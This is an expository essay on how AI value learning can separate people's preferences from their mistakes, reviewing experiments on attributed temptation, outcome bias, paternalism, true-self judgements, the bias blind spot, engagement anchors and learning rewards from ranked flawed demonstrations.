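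Finding the false belief behind a preference doesn't settle how to help. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if she wants to only because she thinks smoking is harmless.

### Passing the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tested whether people explain others' puzzling choices by attributing false beliefs and temptations to them. They showed people the route someone took to lunch on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain.

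In one version, the walker takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This makes little sense whatever she wants. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a doughnut, the shop's other branch was closer to where she started. In another version, she reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

The researchers' computer model can explain both routes by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so a person prefers $100 today. If both rewards are 30 days further away, the preference reverses, because $110 after 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 after 30 days for $3.23. Someone who discounts in this way makes patient plans and abandons them when the reward is close. A naive planner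 doesn't foresee this and takes the route past the doughnut shop expecting to resist, while a sophisticated planner foresees it and takes the long way round.

The model infers a walker's preferences from her route. Unless the first walker is just erratic, she probably values the café more than the doughnut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut when she is near the shop. The second walker also values the café more, but if she valued it very highly, she could have walked past the doughnuts without giving in.

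Evans and colleagues then put the same routes to people in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people had already seen the walker choose the café twice, and knew that she had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated four explanations of one of the routes. Temptation scored highest for the first route and avoiding temptation for the second. The alternatives included a wish for variety, a taste for long walks and a preference for doughnuts.
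- In the second, people saw a single route, knew nothing about the walker's tastes and wrote their own explanations, 31 people for the first route and 40 for the second. This time the noodle shop on the second map was closed, and the walker might not know it. False beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation. Some people suggested that she didn't know about the closer doughnut shop, or that she was heading for noodles and settled for the café.
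- In the third, 50 people saw the walker eat doughnuts twice and reach the café once, by the long route. They then judged which she preferred. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people chose the café.

The third experiment is the most informative, because an observer who only counted meals would conclude that she prefers doughnuts, but 54% of the 50 judges treated one detour as stronger evidence than two doughnuts. With so few judges, that slight majority could easily have been a minority in a larger sample, so the result doesn't show that most people would think she prefers the café.

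The agreement in the second experiment is also limited evidence for the model. The model and the people had the same top three kinds of explanation, but the only remaining category was "other". The result therefore shows that the model covers the kinds of explanation people give, but not that it weighs them as people do. The walker was fictional, so none of the experiments could show whether the judges were right about her. Evans and colleagues accepted this limitation when they used human judgements as the standard for their algorithm, and they made finding a better standard a priority for later work.

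### Seeing the goal behind a failed plan

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave the player in each animation a definite goal and paid people more for guessing it correctly. Their model allows three kinds of mistake. The player may confuse her goal with a similar one, as when someone misspells a word. She may plan only a few steps ahead and run into trouble later. Or she may slip, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place.

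In the first experiment, 18 people watched a player move through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one animation, two locked doors stood in front of the red gem. The player used a key on the first door without collecting the other keys, then got stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, people concluded that she wanted the red gem, although they could see that she would never reach it.

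A model that assumed noisy rationality made the wrong inference when the person made her own goal unreachable. It assumed that people plan perfectly apart from random slips, so it could not easily explain such a mistake. It lowered the probability that she wanted the red gem and raised the probability that she wanted the yellow one, the only gem she could still reach without a key.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched a player stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the tower read "paer", people inferred that the player was trying to spell "pear". The noisy-rationality model favoured words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

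Across all the animations, the full model's inferences correlated with people's average answers at 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the words. Versions of the model that left out one kind of mistake did worse overall. But on some groups of animations, a simpler model did as well or slightly better, mainly when the errors were slips or short detours that random noise could explain.

After each of the last two animations, the researchers also asked people whether the player had made a mistake. Nobody reported a mistake that hadn't happened, and 81% noticed a real one in the maze and 70% in the word task. But people who watched the word task identified slips correctly only 20% of the time, and some could not remember a mistake well enough to describe it. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can allow for a mistake without consciously recognising it. If so, a learner trained only on people's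 answers to "Was that a mistake?" will miss some of the knowledge they show when answering "What was she trying to do?"

These tasks were much easier than working out what someone wants from how they live. People chose the goal from three gems or five words, and wanting to get stuck was never an option. A newer study, *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), uses more natural actions. People saw someone's first move with a set of building blocks and judged which of two structures the person intended to build. The paper's model closely matched their average answers, but the study did not test how people interpret mistakes.

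### When people look for a mistake

People often assume that a choice reflects what the chooser wants. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), participants ranked 47 choices between groups of items by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For example, someone who takes one sweet when she could have had two others probably likes that sweet a lot. Choosing one electric shock over two others is much weaker evidence of a preference for that shock.

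*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sweets rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of models that assume a nearly rational chooser, and that the correlation for the shocks was at least 0.90. But in a dataset of about 10,000 choices between gambles, the correlation between people's actual choices and which gamble had the higher average payoff was only 0.48. Liu and colleagues conclude that people expect others to be more rational than they really are. However, turning down the higher average payoff is not always a mistake, since someone may reasonably dislike risk.

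Observers in this study had different evidence from those in the doughnut experiments, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. A bare choice between sweets doesn't suggest a false belief or a temptation, but observers have a reason to look for one when a walker sets out for a café and ends up in a doughnut shop. People probably start by assuming that a choice was sensible and look for a mistake when that assumption makes the choice hard to explain. Backwards reasoning would lead them to do this if they think mistakes are uncommon.

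People who reason like this will overlook biases that they can't see evidence of. An observer who sees a shopper pick the rightmost of four pairs of stockings has no reason to suspect that the pair's position mattered, and will assume that the shopper liked it. Observers' judgements should therefore be most useful for mistakes that disrupt a visible plan or conflict with what they already know about the person.

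The experiments give less evidence about whether judges agree with one another, because they mostly compare a model with the judges' average response. A model can match that average very well even when the judges are split, as they were over the walker who ate doughnuts twice. The clearest sign of agreement is that nobody in Alanqary and colleagues' experiments reported a mistake that wasn't there.

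### Three chocolate sales

Armstrong describes three variations of a chocolate sale to show what people agree about. In each, a single detail changes the price people will pay.

| What changes | Effect on the price | Verdict Armstrong expects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers first consider the last two digits of their social security number as a price | Higher digits lead to higher offers | Almost everyone calls it a bias |
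| The seller is very rude instead of ordinarily polite | Buyers offer less | People disagree |
| The chocolates taste disgusting instead of delicious | Buyers offer less | Almost everyone calls it a preference |

An observer who knew only the prices would see the same pattern in all three cases. People tell the cases apart by asking whether the detail ought to matter. Taste should matter almost by definition, and the digits shouldn't, because they have nothing to do with chocolate. The seller's manners don't affect the flavour either, but a buyer may reasonably prefer not to reward rudeness.

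In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong describes a theory about what does not matter, which people use to decide whether a detail ought to matter and when two situations are the same. Armstrong chooses cereal over curry at breakfast and curry over cereal at lunch, and nobody thinks this irrational, because people accept that the time of day matters to what someone wants to eat. If his choice switched with the last digit of the date, they would probably call it irrational, because they would regard the two days as the same situation.

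Armstrong suggests that people get their view of what matters from the stories they tell about themselves and others. In these stories, a person has a few rich emotions, such as shame, joy and doubt, rather than thousands of tiny, separate tastes. People dismiss a small, isolated preference as a quirk or a compulsion that they could lose and still be themselves. A typical anchoring experiment takes place in a calm room, with no insults and nothing personal about the number. The only motive present that fits such a story is the wish for chocolate, so people conclude that the change in price must be a bias. A rude seller brings in pride and resentment, which also fit. Armstrong admits that this is rather vague, and that other people and cultures might tell the stories differently.

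The reader who argued that people might enjoy making money-losing trades made the same point about anchoring. Someone who enjoyed being anchored might pay extra for chocolate after hearing a high number because they were also paying for that enjoyment. Conversely, an observer who didn't know that people enjoy films might see a woman buy a cinema ticket every Friday and leave with less money and no goods, and conclude that the cinema was exploiting a flaw in her reasoning.

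Ordinary evidence can still help show whether people enjoy being anchored. A person who loved it would probably look for high numbers before she went shopping and be disappointed if nobody mentioned one. Hardly anyone does this, but an observer can treat that as evidence against the enjoyment only by assuming that people tend to seek out what they enjoy. That is another normative assumption, though a far less controversial one than a ruling on each separate bias.

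Armstrong made his predictions about the sales without running them. Later experiments on anchoring suggest that the effect in the first sale is less reliable than he supposed. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that anchoring is robust in classic tasks, but that studies of what people will pay have had inconsistent results. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk, economists at the University of Warsaw, showed people irrelevant high or low numbers before asking what they would pay for various goods. Some of the purchases were hypothetical, and others were real, with a procedure that gave people a reason to answer honestly. The numbers made a substantial difference only when the purchase was hypothetical.

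Brzozowicz (2020), in *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks*, ran four further laboratory experiments with a cosmetic product and found that the real price of a similar product was the only sort of number that affected what people would pay. That price is relevant because a shopper who doesn't know what a face cream is worth can learn something from the price of another.

These results support the view that anchoring on irrelevant numbers is a bias. If people valued paying a price close to a number they had just heard, they should be willing to spend real money to do so. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk suggest instead that part of the effect may come from people making too little effort to move away from the number. But these experiments measured what buyers would pay, not how onlookers would judge them, so they don't test Armstrong's prediction that people would agree about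 the digits and the taste but disagree about the rude seller. Researchers could test it cheaply by describing the three sales to a few hundred people and asking which changes in price were mistakes.

### The preference stance

If people do agree about the clear cases, the agreement needs an explanation. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) bases his on two of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we treat it as matter that obeys the laws of physics, which works well for planets. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly, which works well for a program that plays Go.

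Armstrong adds a preference stance, in which we treat something as having preferences that it may pursue badly. We take the intentional stance to predict behaviour, and the preference stance to find out what someone wants so that we can help them get it. He argues that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another, and themselves, in the same way.

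Armstrong attributes this shared interpretation to empathy, which he describes as evolved machinery for modelling things as if they were human. People invented gods when they applied it to the weather, but it predicts other people quite well, which makes its division between wants and mistakes look like a discovery. He explains that people's goals, their ideas about their goals and their expectations of one another evolved together. A single system for all of these was probably easier to evolve than a separate one for prediction. An observer without that system could predict people equally well by other means and still conclude that they were fully rational, and he thinks that this observer "would not be wrong".

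Some of this ability appears early in life. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. Preschool children can also infer what someone likes from how far her choices depart from a random draw. Alanqary and colleagues cite a study in which 18-month-olds seemed to allow for other people's errors when helping them. These findings fit the idea that people share inborn mechanisms for this, but children can also learn a good deal in 18 months.

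Language models can interpret people without having evolved empathy. Liu and colleagues gave several models from 2024 the task with the 47 choices. For sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o's rankings and people's was 0.97. For shocks, where people departed further from the rational models, GPT-4o's rankings were closer to people's (0.87) than to either rational model's (at most 0.74). So it seems that a system can learn from human writing at least some of how people interpret choices. That is compatible with Armstrong's view, since people with empathy produced the writing. But the task didn't involve spotting mistakes, so it doesn't show whether an algorithm can learn that part of the ability.

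Armstrong was responding to the commenter Veedrac, who accepted that simplicity cannot distinguish a planner-reward pair from its mirror image but disputed Armstrong's conclusion. Veedrac argued that the theorem does not establish whether a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes is as simple as one who pursues bad outcomes and always fails. On this view, people have brains and feelings, unlike programs drawn at random, and we know something about which mental states are good.

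In the discussion under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. We can put temperatures on a scale where higher numbers mean hotter or on one where they mean colder, and simplicity doesn't favour either. Some things are hotter than others whichever scale we use. Likewise, the fact that many reward functions fit a person's behaviour may show only that her preferences can be written down in many ways. Veedrac found it hard to believe that in some other world people regard what we call suffering as good.

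Armstrong replied that an outside observer with no human assumptions would not describe people as having any specific set of preferences. He doesn't find this troubling, because people can still define their preferences through empathy and reflection. The familiar description of people's preferences takes fewer assumptions than the alternatives for a human but not for a machine, so a machine needs the human way of telling preferences from mistakes, even if it can already predict people perfectly. Veedrac then asked whether this would still hold if the outside observer were superintelligent and fully understood feelings.

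Veedrac's argument is strongest for pain and pleasure. If an observer knew that a woman felt terrible when she burned her hand, it would be very odd to say that she wanted to burn it and kept failing. But the theorem is about behaviour, and this observer also knows her feelings. The observer would still be assuming that people want what feels good and not what feels terrible. That assumption is hard to doubt for a burnt hand, but it helps less with the man who avoids dating sites. He may feel happy on the evenings when he lapses and ashamed the next morning, and an observer who knew exactly how he felt at both times would still have to decide which feeling to trust.

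## Errors and disagreements in judging rationality

When a friend of the man who avoids dating sites decides which of his feelings to trust, her answer may reflect what he wants or only her own views about love and shame. Her judgement is evidence about his preferences only if she would have judged differently had he wanted something else. Psychologists and economists have found that such judgements also vary with factors largely unrelated to the person's preferences, such as how the choice turned out and what the judge would have chosen.

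### Judging decisions by their outcomes

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. His doctor's decision to operate got an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across 140 pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, the students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of pairs and higher after a failure in 9%.

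This outcome bias is separate from hindsight bias, because the students knew the risk was 8% and had all the relevant information the doctor had. One explanation Baron and Hershey offer is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory. People rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count rated it 1.71 and 0.96. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so by a "correct" decision they may partly have meant one that worked.

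People also judged a failed operation more harshly when the doctor had chosen it (0.45) than when the patient had (0.90), although they rated successful operations about the same. Of the people who judged the doctor's failed decision, 29 mentioned ethical concerns, but nobody who judged the patient's failed decision did. Some of them were probably judging whether a doctor should make this choice at all, which is a different question from whether the patient wanted the operation.

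Collecting more labels would not remove outcome bias, because some sensible gambles fail much more often than others. If the gap in the heart case applied to every gamble, a sensible gamble that succeeds 92% of the time would get an average rating of 1.69, and an equally sensible one that succeeds 10% of the time would get 0.79. An AI trained on these ratings would too often treat long shots, such as applying for a job that hundreds of people want, as mistakes, and would therefore overestimate how much people want to avoid risk.

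Developers could avoid this by asking for judgements before anyone knows the outcome. But Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A crash, for example, is some reason to suspect that the driver ignored a warning. Hiding outcomes therefore works best when judges can see the information the decision-maker had.

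### Imposing one's own ideals

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020), 303 people decided which payments a stranger could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €3 today plus €10 in six months; or €5 today plus €1 in six months. Participants could remove options or just advise against them. The stranger ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one could not spare the stranger the effort of resisting it.

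Participants removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. In 65% of the cases where they removed something, they said the smaller menu was better for the stranger.

The most patient participants were the strictest with strangers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if participants were protecting strangers from a weakness they saw in themselves. The most patient participants let strangers take €0.61 less today than the least patient ones did, and the gap was €1.66 when participants had to pick a single option for the stranger. Their views on real policies showed the same pattern, with lighter drinkers giving more support to higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

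Participants seem to have imposed restrictions because they disapproved of impatience itself, not to correct for the temptation of immediate money. When the researchers delayed every payment by a week, participants expected strangers to choose more patiently but did not relax their restrictions.

The participants' decisions depended partly on the stranger's preferences. Among strangers who called themselves impatient, they let those who often regretted their decisions take €0.31 less today than those who were happy being impatient. That is about half the difference between the most and least patient participants. So these judgements contain information about the stranger, but also a good deal about the judge.

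Participants also expected strangers to choose much as they themselves would. Among those who ever removed an option, the least patient expected strangers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient expected. As a result, the most patient participants were the most likely to underestimate how many strangers their restrictions would affect.

An AI trained on labels from unusually patient people would treat many ordinary choices as lapses of self-control. Recruiting judges who are as patient as the population on average would reduce this problem, but the labels would still be wrong for unusual people. For example, the judges would think a woman had made a mistake if she took €5 today instead of a larger sum later because her rent was due.

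### Approving of one desire over another

People often describe inner conflict in terms of a "true self", the deepest part of who someone is. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to think behaviour reflects someone's true self when they consider it morally good than when they consider it bad, and that these judgements depend on the observer's own values.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans; the originals had 130 and 201 participants. Participants read about people who had changed, each described as different from the participant "in almost every way". When someone overcame alcoholism, 65% said the change came from the person's true self, compared with 35% when someone became an alcoholic. The good change got more true-self answers in six of eight such comparisons. In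 one, about a boss, the bad change got more.

The political differences were larger than in the original study. On a nine-point true-self scale, liberals rated changes in a liberal direction 6.11 and changes in a conservative direction 4.89. Conservatives rated the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. One of the conservative changes was from homosexuality to heterosexuality, which is roughly the change the man with the blocking software wants.

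Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that observers do not decide which desires belong to a person's true self by asking which ones she endorses. Most people think that a heroin addict's craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers usually explain this by saying that she rejects the craving. But if she is disgusted by heroin and wishes she weren't, because all her friends use it, people tend to see the disgust as part of her true self even though she rejects it. When neither desire seems good or bad, as when a student longs to study one subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another, most people see the longing as part of her true self.

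This is a problem for any learner that learns people's meta-preferences from observers. Armstrong's proposal lets a person's higher-order preferences overrule her cravings by default. Observers would support that for the addict, but only because they disapprove of heroin, and they would oppose it for the student.

The evidence is indirect, since a desire can belong to someone's true self and still lead to a mistake. A generous woman who gives away her rent money may be expressing her deepest character and still be wrong to do it. But when two desires conflict, asking which one is really the person's own comes close to asking which one a helper should serve. An AI trained on liberals' answers would probably treat the man's software as the mistake, while one trained on conservatives' answers would probably choose his lapses. Either answer could come from the judge's politics rather than from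 anything about the man.

### "Rational", "reasonable" and culture

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked people how a "rational" person and a "reasonable" person would behave in economic games. In one, a player decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger, who has to accept it. People expected a reasonable player to give more than a rational one. In another, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. People predicted that a reasonable person would cooperate in 303 of 387 answers, and that a rational person would in 190.

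If developers ask whether a gift was "rational", they will get more labels saying it was a mistake than if they ask whether it was "reasonable". An AI trained on the first set of labels might conclude that people want to keep their money and give it away by mistake. Always asking whether a choice was "reasonable" has the opposite risk, because judges may approve of choices that are fair to others but that the person did not want. It would be better to ask whether the choice served what the person wanted, including what they wanted for other people.

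People prefer different standards for themselves and for others. Across games, negotiations and legal disputes, participants more often wanted a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other side. So users might want their own AI assistant to apply the rational standard and other people's assistants to apply the reasonable one.

Grossmann and colleagues repeated the $10 question in Pakistan with bank staff, street merchants and villagers who relied mostly on barter. Overall, people again expected a reasonable person to give more than a rational one. The difference was clear among the merchants and villagers but not statistically significant among the bank staff. A team that tested its questions only on the bank staff might have concluded that the wording hardly mattered. In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025)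 found that people distinguish between the two standards in English-speaking Western samples and in a sample of 697 Mandarin speakers.

Culture may also affect whether people see a choice as a mistake. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Hindus in India explained the behaviour of people they knew. American adults referred more to a person's character and Indian adults more to the circumstances, while young children in the two countries differed little. If someone misses a loan payment, a judge who thinks she is careless will call it a mistake, but one who thinks she was paying for a relative's treatment may call it the right choice. Miller studied explanations, not judgements of rationality, so this effect on verdicts is only a plausible guess.

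### Judging oneself and judging others

Self-assessments avoid some of these problems because people judge themselves by their own ideals, not a stranger's. But people have trouble seeing their own biases. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people consider themselves less prone to various biases than others, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues later found that people with a larger blind spot are more likely to ignore advice.

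Asking people directly how biased they are encourages them to flatter themselves. *Bias in bias recognition* (2020) avoided this by asking people to predict thoughts and behaviour in specific situations, and still found that people expect existing beliefs and social stigma to influence others but not themselves. Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, also found this blind spot in 88 children aged 7 to 10. Older children sometimes showed a bigger blind spot, mainly because they were more sceptical of other people.

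These studies show that people judge themselves and others differently, but not which judgement is right. People might underestimate their own biases, overestimate everyone else's, or both. To find out, researchers need to compare the judgements with what people do.

*Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2016) compares people's predictions about their own procrastination with their predictions about other people's. Students were overconfident about how early they would hand in an assignment, but they predicted their classmates' behavior significantly more accurately. The published version measures present bias, the extra weight people give to the present, in an online experiment where participants had to do some work. A score of 1 means no present bias, and lower scores mean more. Participants' actual score was 0.82, but they estimated 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves.

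Leaving aside ordinary discounting, someone with a score of 0.82 would put off 10 minutes of tedious work today even if it meant doing 12 minutes tomorrow. Participants expected others to accept about 11.5 minutes, which is nearly right, but they expected that they themselves would rather do the 10 minutes today.

So other people are better, on average, at predicting how much someone will procrastinate, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are better at judging whether she should have done the work today. Participants in Ambuehl and colleagues' study also expected strangers to be more patient when all payments were a week away, but this did not make them less strict. They foresaw the bias but did not use it to decide what was good for the stranger.

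### Which judgement to trust

The more reliable source therefore depends on what the learner needs to know about a choice:

| What the learner needs to know | Better source | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How often a person will procrastinate | Other people, or her own record | People notice procrastination in others but not in themselves |
| Whether she wanted to put the work off | The person herself | Others tend to apply their own ideals |
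| Which considerations she weighed | The person herself | People report these fairly accurately |
| Whether something she didn't notice influenced her | Someone who knows about the bias | She can't report it, and ordinary observers won't suspect it |
| Whether she misjudged a probability | Someone who can work out the answer | People are often confident in the wrong answer |
| Whether a gamble was sensible | Anyone with her information who doesn't know the outcome | The outcome affects the verdict |

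When a person and an outsider disagree about whether the person's choice was rational, the outsider's reason often shows how much weight his judgement deserves. Suppose a woman takes €5 today instead of €15 in six months, and her brother calls this a mistake. If he says that she thought she would get the €15 today, the learner can check this claim about her beliefs by asking her. If he says that she always regrets such choices, the learner can look at what she said about earlier ones. But if he only says "Patience is a virtue", as one participant in the experiment wrote to a stranger, he is stating his own ideals, and his judgement should count for very little.

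The learner could also tell her the brother's reason and ask again. If she misread the offer, she will probably change her mind. This works less well with disputed principles, because a persuasive argument can change people's answers in either direction, as the repeat of Slovic and Tversky's test showed.

An outsider's observations can be useful even when their judgement isn't. The friend of the man who avoids dating sites has seen that he is happy on the evenings when he lapses. He may have forgotten this or be too ashamed to say it, so the learner should take her report seriously. Her opinion that his happiness matters more than his shame deserves less weight, because it may come from her own values. If he hears about those evenings and still wants the software, their disagreement is no longer about facts. The learner should then remain uncertain, and has good reason to avoid steps he could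 not undo.

### When imperfect judgements still help

Under certain conditions, judgements can be useful even when they are inaccurate. Behaviour contains errors too, and if judges make different errors from those in the behaviour, the two sources can correct each other.

The basic condition for learning from judges is that they say "mistake" more often when the choice was a mistake than when it wasn't. Suppose a learner can't tell from a woman's behaviour whether she wants cake, and thinks the odds are even. A judge who is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, multiplies the odds in favour of his answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Three such judges who agree multiply the odds by about 12.7 if their errors are independent. If they always agree because they share an outlook, the second and third add nothing. If they would call eating cake a mistake whatever she wanted, their judgements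 leave the odds unchanged, however many judges there are.

Judgements can also repeat the errors in behaviour. The shopper who picked the rightmost stockings would give the same reason for her choice whether or not position had influenced her, and so would an onlooker, so neither can help the learner.

The learner also needs a rough idea of how accurate the judges are on the kind of choice in question. Suppose it believes that three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, but on long shots that failed they are each right only 40% of the time. If all three say that a failed long shot was a mistake, the learner multiplies the odds of a mistake by 12.7 when it should multiply them by about 0.3, which is a larger error than ignoring the judges and leaving the odds unchanged.

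Even judgements that are consistently wrong can help if the learner knows the direction of the error. Present bias makes people take too much money today, while very patient judges want them to take too little. If both errors affect a particular choice, the amount the person wants lies between what she takes and what the judges would allow. This tells the learner much more than her behaviour alone would.

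Researchers can detect some of these errors without knowing what anyone really wants, by varying something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes. Baron and Hershey varied the outcome, Ambuehl and colleagues compared judges with different tastes, and Lee and Feldman compared judges with different politics. This method requires a normative assumption about what should not matter, but the assumption is modest, since few people think that a judge's politics determine what a stranger wants.

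The method fails when all the judges share a bias, because the bias then causes no disagreement between them. If every judge values sobriety, they will agree that a drinker's relapse was a mistake, and would probably do so even if the drinker had no wish to stop. A learner that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would be most confident in these judgements.

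## Turning judgements into training data

A woman eats a packet of crisps at midnight. She may have wanted them, or she may have been tempted against her own wishes. Both explanations predict that she eats the crisps, so suppose the learner starts with even odds. Then she says "I shouldn't have." If the learner assumes that she would say this 30% of the time after a snack she wanted and 80% of the time after a lapse, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of temptation by 0.8/0.3, and the probability rises from 50% to about 73%. If she had said nothing, it would have fallen to about 22%, because the learner would expect silence 20% of the time after a lapse and 70% of the time after a snack she wanted.

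The remark is informative only because the two percentages differ. If she is someone who apologises for nearly everything she eats, and says "I shouldn't have" 80% of the time in both cases, the probability stays at 50%. A learner that wrongly kept the 30% figure would reach 73% after one such apology and 95% after three. The correct percentages can't be learned from any record of her snacks and remarks, because it doesn't show which snacks she wanted.

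Suppose her flatmate, whose judgements are as reliable as hers, also says that she shouldn't have eaten the crisps. If he judges independently, the probability of temptation rises from 73% to 88%. If he repeats her judgement half the time, the probability rises only to 79%, and if he always repeats it, the probability doesn't change.

Every method of training on judgements has to get these reliabilities from somewhere.

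### One signal that is almost never wrong

One option is to assume that a single signal is almost perfectly reliable and use it to interpret the rest. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with three days of data on how Twitter users responded to notifications that an algorithm had selected. Users could engage with a notification, for example by opening it, replying or watching a video, or they could click "See less often". The researchers assumed that nobody clicks "See less often" on something they value. They call such a signal an anchor. In the crisps example, an anchor would reduce the 30% to zero, so one remark would be conclusive.

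The anchor also shows how strongly the other signals indicate value, so nobody has to decide in advance how much each should count. Suppose users value half of all notifications and reject 1% of them with "See less often". All the rejections fall in the half they don't value, so they reject 2% of that half. If they reject only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then they don't value about a tenth of those, and a reply indicates value about 90% of the time.

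The full method requires three assumptions about the anchor. First, a user's likelihood of rejecting a notification must depend on whether she values it, whatever else she has done. Second, rejecting it must not cause any of her other behaviour. Third, a rejection must be equally strong evidence of whether she values the notification, whatever she did beforehand.

The simple arithmetic fails if people look at a notification before rejecting it. If users reject 3% of the notifications they open, the arithmetic implies that they don't value 150% of them, so the probability that they value one is −50%. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem and replaced the negative values with zero. The table gives their estimates of the probability that a user values a notification, given one thing she did with it. They started from a probability of 50%.

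| What the user did | Model treats all signals as independent | Model includes only required steps, such as opening before replying | Model also lets users look before rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 0% | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |

The last model also learned that a long session in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there from her home screen (91%), but weaker evidence if she was already using the app (64%).

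Milli and colleagues judged the estimates by whether they looked reasonable, not by asking users what they valued. Some of the inputs were also rough, such as the assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random. Temptation could also distort the estimates, because a user who can't stop watching videos she would rather avoid may seldom click "See less often" on them. The model would then treat her watching as a sign that she values the videos.

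A positive signal would probably make a worse anchor. Twitter users sometimes marked a post as a favourite just to bookmark it or to end a conversation. More recently, Sharma and colleagues found that people gave above-average ratings to chatbot conversations that could harm them. The choice of anchor matters a great deal because the approach, as Milli later summarised it, assumes rationality for one strong signal to learn how to interpret all the others.

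### Ranking and weighting flawed attempts

Judges can also compare whole attempts at a task. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, gave a learner a small set of poor attempts, ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of an attempt. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for two attempts, the model says that B ranks above A with probability

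e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

The researchers adjust the network until these probabilities fit the ranking, then train an agent to maximize the learned reward.

If the ranking is right, it excludes some of the absurd explanations that are consistent with the behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere cannot explain why one attempt is better than another, and the negative of the true reward function would reverse the ranking. The method can also overcome the limit that Christiano described, because the learner looks for what makes the better attempts better and can then do more of it.

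The researchers took attempts at eight Atari video games by partly trained game-playing programs and ranked them by their actual scores. The trained agent beat the best of these attempts in seven games, and in four it scored more than twice as much. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best attempt. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored nothing, although the best attempt had scored 13,235. When the researchers used attempts by human beginners instead, also ranked by score, the agent beat the best one in three of five games.

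Brown and colleagues also tested wrong rankings. In a simulated hopping task, the method tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. They then asked online workers which of two Atari videos showed the better performance. They collected six answers per pair, took the most common, and discarded ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. The resulting labels were right for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. If six workers were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 91% of the time, excluding ties. So the workers were either less than 70% accurate or tended to make the same mistakes. Even so, the agent outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games.

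The method sometimes needs no judges. Brown and colleagues ranked a learning program's attempts by date, assuming it improved with practice, and the results were mostly as good as with true rankings. A 2026 proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggests a limit, because watching someone improve may reveal only her best option and not how she values the others. The assumption of improvement also suits video games better than temptations such as midnight snacks. A person may give in to the same temptation for years, and then the order of her attempts doesn't show which were better.

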